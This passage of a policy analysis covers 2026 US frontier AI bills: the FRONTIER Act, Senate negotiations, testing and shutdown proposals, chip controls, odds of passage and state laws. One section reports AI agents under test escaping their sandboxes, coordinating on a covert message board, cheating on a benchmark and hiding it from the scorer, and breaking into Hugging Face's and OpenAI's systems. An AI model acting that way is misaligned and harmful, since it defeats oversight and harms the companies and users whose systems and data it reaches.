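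Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft did too little to justify overriding the states. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal think tank, called it the best federal framework yet introduced but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

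### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took much of this advice. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the draft's frontier safety rules and dropped most of the rest, including the cybersecurity extension. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks.
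- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuous assessment by an outside organization with a federal license.

Those outside organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce would license them and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day.

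The FRONTIER Act's incident rule would require a developer to report that it had lost control of its model. This would fill a gap in CIRCIA, the 2022 cyberattack reporting law, which puts the duty to report on the victim. Republican Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the bill's sponsors, noted in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

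The bill would also let the secretary of commerce halt a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company could request a hearing but generally could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

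### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

Press accounts sometimes confuse the preemption clauses in the June draft and the July bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), for example, gives the pending bill the June draft's three-year limit, but preemption under the July bill has no end date.

The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June one. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. California could probably keep its training data law, but it would permanently lose much of its frontier safety law.

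The word "new" could cause disputes over laws that states have already passed. The clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as passing them, though the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes it only as stopping states from passing new ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. A court might read "new" to mean anything beyond what the federal act requires.

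The preemption clause would also protect some developers that have no duties under the bill. The federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but the clause covers any company that builds an AI model. If a small company trained a dangerous model below that threshold, federal law would not require an audit and a state could not require one. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

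The clause's timing is also a problem because it has no delayed start date. It would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits. The under secretary, whose office the bill creates in a single line of its definitions, would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. The cybersecurity agency CISA already existed when Congress asked it for a reporting rule, and it still took more than four years.

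Safety groups preferred the July bill to the June draft, but many still wanted changes. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption clause and says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another critique, says more precisely that members of the public, including employees, could report incidents to the under secretary, but that the sponsors had dropped the June draft's job protections for employees who do so.

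The sponsors reply that a single standard is better than 50. Republican Scott Franklin of Florida told Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that the bill focuses on the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That focus makes the cost of following several states' laws a weaker argument for a national standard than it is for privacy. Companies that each spend billions of dollars on AI can afford more compliance lawyers than a small shop can.

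In November Trahan revised the proposal to make its federal standards a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. The change would meet the safety groups' main objection but remove much of what industry wanted from a federal law. At the end of the month, the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for one national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

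The House bill has not advanced since its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only its same-day referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

### The Senate negotiations

Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent the summer negotiating a separate Senate bill. Under the terms Reuters reported in September, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

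The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Some Republicans wanted industry to lead. Tillis, for example, suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then put some of their rules into law.

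Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak and wanted independent testing. On September 16 a coalition of safety, consumer and family groups made similar demands in a letter to Senate leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asks for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The July FRONTIER Act would not set a federal floor. It goes some way toward the other two demands, though developers would still choose many of their own risk thresholds.

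By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz had cancelled one markup before the August recess. He told Everett and Gold that without agreement between the parties, any markup "would have to be during a lame duck" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### Testing, shutdowns and a company's own bill

Hawley and Blumenthal have replaced their licensing outline with a narrower bill on testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. It would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would make sure it continued.

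A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Department instead. Trahan defended that choice in September, saying it would keep AI safety in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

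Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its own bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a license. The FRONTIER Act differs mainly in letting the government stop a model first and defend its decision in court afterward. Anthropic's version would better protect a company from officials who used a safety claim to punish it because they disliked it, but even a few days in court could be too long if a model were helping someone release a pathogen.

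Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Some of that criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would prevent the federal government from using its other powers to restrict a model on the same grounds. Other critics said Anthropic's draft let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act also sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough."

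More proposals appeared after the November elections. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of their SAFE AI legislation. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presents it as a broad bipartisan safety bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Another plan from that month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would borrow from nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

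| Proposal | Main requirements | Who would enforce it | Effect on state law | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley outline (2023) | Licenses for advanced models | New oversight body; private lawsuits | Not settled in the outline | Never a full bill |
| Moratorium (2025) | None for developers | No federal regulator | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
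| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Public safety frameworks and incident response | Federal officials and state attorneys general | Three-year ban on regulating model development | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date | In House committees |
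| Trahan revision (November 2026) | A revised version of the FRONTIER Act | Federal and state officials | Floor | Proposed |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft (2026) | Duty of care; power to block releases | Federal government, with court challenges | Would override state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill (2025) | Government tests before release | Energy Department | No preemption | In committee |
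| Lieu-Moran bill (2026) | Kill switches and shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | No reported preemption | No floor vote |
| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | Outside evaluation; limited power to block models | Federal government, through a court | Would override some state laws | Under revision |
| SAFE AI outline (November 2026) | Broad safety legislation | Not yet in bill form | Not yet in bill form | Outline |

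### Chips and the defense bill

The AI measures closest to passing in the lame duck session concern exports. In July 2026 members added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defense bill. For at least 18 months, it would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling China any chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The government now allows some sales of previous-generation chips to China, case by case.

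Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a different chip measure from the defense bill after Nvidia opposed it. This time the provisions seem to have the committee approval that such additions usually need. Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach three export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not released the final text by December 5.

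Export controls could slow Chinese developers, but they put no safety duties on American ones. Some senators also sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill, which might have affected American developers more directly (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to limit what they sell, so companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model could face a lawsuit. An exemption could remove that risk, but it could also protect large developers that cooperate against smaller ones.

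Previous defense bills have also included AI provisions. The one that passed in December 2025 created a Pentagon committee to study the most advanced AI, and it restricted some American investment in Chinese AI companies. Neither provision regulates how American companies build or release their models.

### A select committee on AI

Some Senate Democrats want to change how the chamber handles AI before choosing a bill. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader and suggested a select committee on AI. He also asked the next leader to support outside evaluation of models and to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes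 select committee on AI* (2026).

A select committee could build expertise and hold hearings on subjects now divided among Commerce, Judiciary, Banking and Armed Services. Its effect on legislation would depend on whether it could approve bills. Many select committees can only investigate, and if this one had the same limit, the existing committees would still control legislation. If it could approve bills, the chairs of those committees would have to give up authority over one of the most prominent subjects in Congress, so they have a strong reason to resist. Hickenlooper wrote that the new committee could "complement" the existing ones, which suggests an investigative role. In that case, a frontier AI bill would probably still go through Commerce, where Cantwell could regain the chair.

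## Do the conditions for passage hold for frontier AI bills?

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed AI safety bill, so most of the answers below are about it. A bill that only required testing or incident reports would do better on some of the seven questions, while one that only overrode state laws would do worse on nearly all of them.

### Scope and agreement between the parties

The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than a general privacy law. It deals with catastrophic risk, and its heaviest duties would fall on only a few companies. But while CIRCIA, the cyberattack reporting law, created one main duty, the FRONTIER Act combines several kinds of duties with new emergency powers, and each of these gives someone a reason to object.

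AI bills may get broader next year, and broad technology bills have seldom passed. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants action on data center costs, chip exports and competition between online platforms as well as safety.

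Members of both parties have sponsored AI safety bills together, but Republican leaders have doubted that Congress needs to act. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, Roll Call reported. Senators at a hearing later that month disagreed about whether slowing AI would help China, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

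The parties' disagreement over AI rules should be easier to settle than the one over Section 230, where they want companies to do opposite things. A Republican who wants no AI rules might still accept mild ones.

### State law and lawsuits

Preemption is as unsettled for AI as it was for privacy. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting stricter rules on three subjects, Lori Trahan's November revision would let them, and industry groups still want a single set of national rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a federal minimum that states can exceed more likely than a limit they can't, but gives companies less reason to support the bill.

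The other half of the privacy dispute, over who can sue, may also return. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trahan plans a bill to clarify that companies can be held responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Republican Josh Hawley made a similar argument at the September hearing, comparing developers to someone who breaks a thing and has to pay for it. Liability therefore has support in both parties, but a bill that included it would probably lose the support of some companies that accept audits.

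Congress could avoid both disputes by passing Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill, which doesn't preempt state law or require a decision on who can sue.

### A divided industry and its election money

Leading AI developers have asked for some regulation, which social media companies rarely did before they faced a bill they disliked. Anthropic drafted its own bill, and OpenAI's chief executive proposed licensing in 2023. President Trump found this odd, asking in a September post when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

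The AI industry funds political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

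AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's frontier safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

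The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that the side this money backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

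These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans were losing close races everywhere. Still, members of Congress now have less reason to fear the networks. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money could matter more in committee negotiations, which few voters follow.

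### Leaders, committees and the president

Congressional leaders will be friendlier to AI rules in January. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work. Schumer's office says AI will be a "top priority," and Van Hollen has made it central to his campaign for Schumer's job. Van Hollen also wants to change Senate procedure so that bills powerful companies oppose cannot stall indefinitely (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

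AI falls under the jurisdiction of every standing committee in the Senate, so committees have many possible grounds for dispute. In the House, the FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the Science Committee, has promised "responsible regulations." Van Hollen wants a joint committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu has suggested a select committee in the House. A contest for control could delay a bill, but lobbyists in the study of 98 issues seldom named such contests as an obstacle.

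The president is a bigger obstacle to passage. On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early October he announced a White House task force on superintelligence. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

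These statements suggest that Trump would veto the FRONTIER Act in its present form but might sign something he could describe as light. However, his past positions don't reliably predict what he will do, as his reversals on TikTok show.

### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and probably 259 House seats to the Republicans' 176, according to Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*. If every member votes, and every Democrat supports an AI bill, they would need:

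| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Winning four Republican senators looks feasible. Hawley has his own AI bill, and John Thune and Ted Cruz spent the summer negotiating one, though theirs would override state laws. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, because few senators are in the ideological center. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate if every Democrat joined them.

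The House would be harder. The FRONTIER Act, the Lieu-Moran bill and the SAFE AI outline have at least five Republican sponsors between them, far short of 31. Republicans who support a bill often refuse to override a veto by a president of their own party. Abolishing the filibuster would not remove this obstacle.

None of the frontier safety bills is attached to a must-pass bill or has its own deadline. Democrats could attach one to next year's defense or spending bill, and Trump would then have to veto the whole package to stop it. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But such additions usually need approval from committee leaders in both parties, so Democrats would still need Republican support.

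### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without any person telling them to. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The behavior began during training in May. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another. But they could use a shared service that supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and the service gradually turned into a message board. Two weeks later an agent found a way to reach the internet through the service.

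An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed.

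One of the tests, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By July 8, agents stuck on the test had built a new message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Within four hours they worked out how to cheat on any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened.

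Many agents already had the answers they needed. But they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they spent days trying to keep the scorer from detecting their cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the effort gained them nothing.

The search for solutions led the agents to Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that users had accidentally made public and shared them on the message board. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 coordinated their work, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop data from being copied. Others broke into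 OpenAI's own systems and took control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported finding no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The company had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests. It later concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, had it been running, would have warned staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training.

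### What the break-in changed in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had published a draft seven weeks earlier. The clearest political effects came in September. Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*), and senators from both parties sent the company questions. Hawley and Blumenthal then cited the incident in a letter demanding a vote on their testing bill. At about the same time, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival. Altman declined to testify at Hawley's September 30 hearing. The day before the hearing, a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the break-in, as Liu reported. California filed a separate suit on November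 16 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). Neither chamber has voted on a safety bill.

This response is not unusually slow. CIRCIA became law ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TAKE IT DOWN Act 19 months after a classmate made fake images of Elliston Berry, and FOSTA about two years after the Backpage ruling. At the same pace, a law responding to the Hugging Face incident would pass between May 2027 and the summer of 2028.

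The Hugging Face attack has less political force than those events, which did obvious harm to ordinary people. It harmed a technology company in ways few people could see, which makes it more like the Three Mile Island accident than the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

The incident also supports some remedies better than others. The main model involved was never meant for release, so a law requiring tests only before release might have missed it. A duty to report serious incidents would fit better, since OpenAI staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in and no outside official knew. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A count like this may help a bill's sponsors more than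 any single incident, as the FTC's survey of children's websites helped COPPA's sponsors.

### What voters want

Most American voters want new AI regulations and think the Trump administration and Congress are not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in October (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*). But they care more about other issues. Gallup found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the midterms (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

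Voters react more strongly to data centers. EconoTimes reports that 72% of people in another poll opposed having one in their community, and in November voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Congress could respond to that opposition without addressing frontier safety. Schumer has named data centers' effect on electricity bills as a priority. The current Senate's first major business after the election was a bill to speed up permits for data centers and other projects, according to PBS News' *Senate returns to Capitol Hill days after Democrats win back control* (2026).

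Public support for AI rules therefore makes it safer to vote for a bill, but it gives leaders little reason to spend scarce floor time on one. KOSA, for example, stalled even though it was popular.

### Does AI break the pattern?

The best argument that AI is different starts with the risk, which keeps growing while Congress waits. The encryption dispute could last 30 years because people could tolerate the stalemate. AI agents are becoming more capable every few months, and each new incident could reopen the question, perhaps with worse harm, while sponsors need to pass a bill only once. Sponsors also face fewer opponents, because a frontier safety law could apply to a handful of companies, some of which want rules, whereas CIRCIA and the general privacy bills covered far more organizations. If an agent shut down a hospital next year, Congress would already have draft bills, and the majority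 leaders in both chambers would already have promised to act.

One reason to expect frontier AI bills to stall too is that earlier bills had most of these advantages. Some large technology companies supported KOSA, and business groups have long wanted a federal privacy law, but in both cases on terms that the other side would not accept. Many AI companies likewise want federal rules mainly to replace state ones. Delay also suits developers, who can keep releasing models without a new law, just as WhatsApp could add encryption without one. Members of Congress from California, New York and Illinois also now have their states' frontier safety laws to defend.

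The second argument is stronger for a bill like the FRONTIER Act. Agreement on state law and support from leaders best separated past bills that passed from those that failed, and AI bills have neither in full. The features that make AI unusual, such as repeated incidents and a small number of companies, did not separate them as well. The first argument is more persuasive for a narrow bill, which could leave state law alone and take advantage of the next incident.

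### Which kinds of bill are likeliest to pass?

The ranking below runs from most to least likely to become law by January 2029, when the next Congress ends. The entries use the same "yes," "partly" and "no" scale as the comparison table and account for the coming change of majority.

| Kind of bill | Narrow? | Parties agree? | State law and enforcement settled? | Companies accept it? | Leaders behind it? | Vehicle or deadline? | Triggering event? |
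|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2. Testing and incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| 3. Power to block models | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| 4. Duty of care | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| 5. Preemption alone | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

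Chip export controls come first because they are already in the defense bill negotiations and the responsible committee leaders support them. Nvidia opposes them, but the TikTok law passed over a company's objections as part of a larger package.

Testing and incident reporting come second. Both parties have sponsored versions, companies already do some testing with the government, and neither requirement has to displace state law.

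The FRONTIER Act, the Senate negotiators' terms and Anthropic's draft all include a power to block models. The main dispute is whether officials must go to court before or after they act, which leaves room for compromise. But Democrats would be giving the power to Trump's appointees, and Republicans would have to worry about the next president's appointees. A duty of care ranks slightly lower because it is broader and would reopen the argument that has held up KOSA, over who decides what counts as reasonable.

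Preemption alone is the least likely. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in 2025, and Democrats will soon control both chambers.

### A rough probability for testing and incident reporting

The comparison table can help estimate the chance that the next Congress will pass a law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside testing or report serious incidents. The table's pass rate is far too high to use as a starting point, but the table can show how much more common a feature is among laws than among stalled bills.

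1. Start with a typical proposal. Baumgartner and colleagues put the chance of success within two years at 24% if the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% if it was.
2. Adjust for the bill's features. Eight of the nine laws (89%) were narrow and had settled state law and enforcement, compared with two of the 12 stalled bills (17%). That combination was therefore about 5.3 times as common among laws. Multiplying the odds by 5.3 raises 24% to 63%, and 6% to 25%.
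3. Do the same for bills without both features. They made up 11% of the laws and 83% of the stalled bills, so the odds fall by a factor of 7.5. The chances become 4% and 1%.
4. Weigh the four cases. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that sponsors produce a narrow bill with those disputes settled, and a one-in-three chance that Trump does not oppose it.

| | Trump does not oppose it (1/3) | Trump opposes it (2/3) |
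|---|---|---|
| Narrow and settled (1/2) | 63% | 25% |
| Not both (1/2) | 4% | 1% |

The weighted average is about 20%, or one in five.

The weights in step 4 are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If both chances were one in four, the result would be 10%. If sponsors had a three-in-four chance of settling the disputes and Trump were as likely to accept the bill as oppose it, the result would be 34%. The 25% figure may also be too high, since Trump could veto the bill and the lobbying study counted policy changes that did not need a new law. Lowering that figure to 10% would reduce the result to about 15%.

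Published forecasts are vaguer. Reuters says any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump is president. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability is "much higher than people anticipate," because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He gave no number. The estimate of one in five does not separately account for such a crisis, so anyone who expects a much more harmful AI incident before 2029 would have reason to raise it.

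## Can state laws fill the gap?

Some frontier AI rules will apply even if Congress passes none. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. States also moved first on privacy, where their laws have had several years to show results.

### The privacy precedent

California passed its privacy law in June 2018 to keep a stricter measure off the ballot. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had paid for the campaign behind the measure and agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature acted in time. Both chambers passed the law unanimously. From 2020, Californians could find out what data a company held about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it, but they could sue only over certain data breaches.

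Some companies extended these rights to everyone. Microsoft, for example, said in 2019 that it would honor the law's main rights throughout the United States. But a website can usually tell roughly where a visitor lives, so a company could instead limit the rights to Californians. People elsewhere generally had to wait for their own state to act, and 28 states still have no general privacy law.

State privacy laws spread widely, but most of the states that passed one copied Virginia's weaker law instead of California's. Virginia's 2021 law, which Amazon drafted, according to Reuters, gives people similar rights but creates no new agency and allows no private lawsuits. It also gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

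Compliance was poor at first. In 2020 Consumer Reports had volunteers ask 214 data brokers to stop selling their data. On 42.5% of the brokers' sites, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link that California required. California announced its first settlement in August 2022, when the retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Connecticut announced its first in 2025, for $85,000. California has since brought many more cases, largely because its privacy agency has its own staff to bring them.

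### From liability to transparency

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went much further than its current one. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, build in a way to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Companies renting out computing power would have had to check their customers' identities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, cites experts who told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

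Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Other critics had a similar worry about the fixed computing threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold and differs mainly in what it requires of developers.

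California's SB 53 relies on disclosure instead of liability. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. For example, legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text as reproduced in the AI law database AGORA, puts most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. Employees who work on safety can report serious dangers to the attorney general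 without losing their jobs.

A company largely sets its own limits under this system. If it promises in its framework not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, California can fine the company for breaking that promise. A competitor that promised less would have less to comply with, so the law could discourage ambitious promises. But companies have to publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists could see if one was weak.

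### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill set broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

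The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the bill's rules with a text modeled on California's law. But New York also created an office within its financial regulator to carry out the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register with this office, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

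Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making it the first state to require an annual outside audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids tying the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but doesn't check whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

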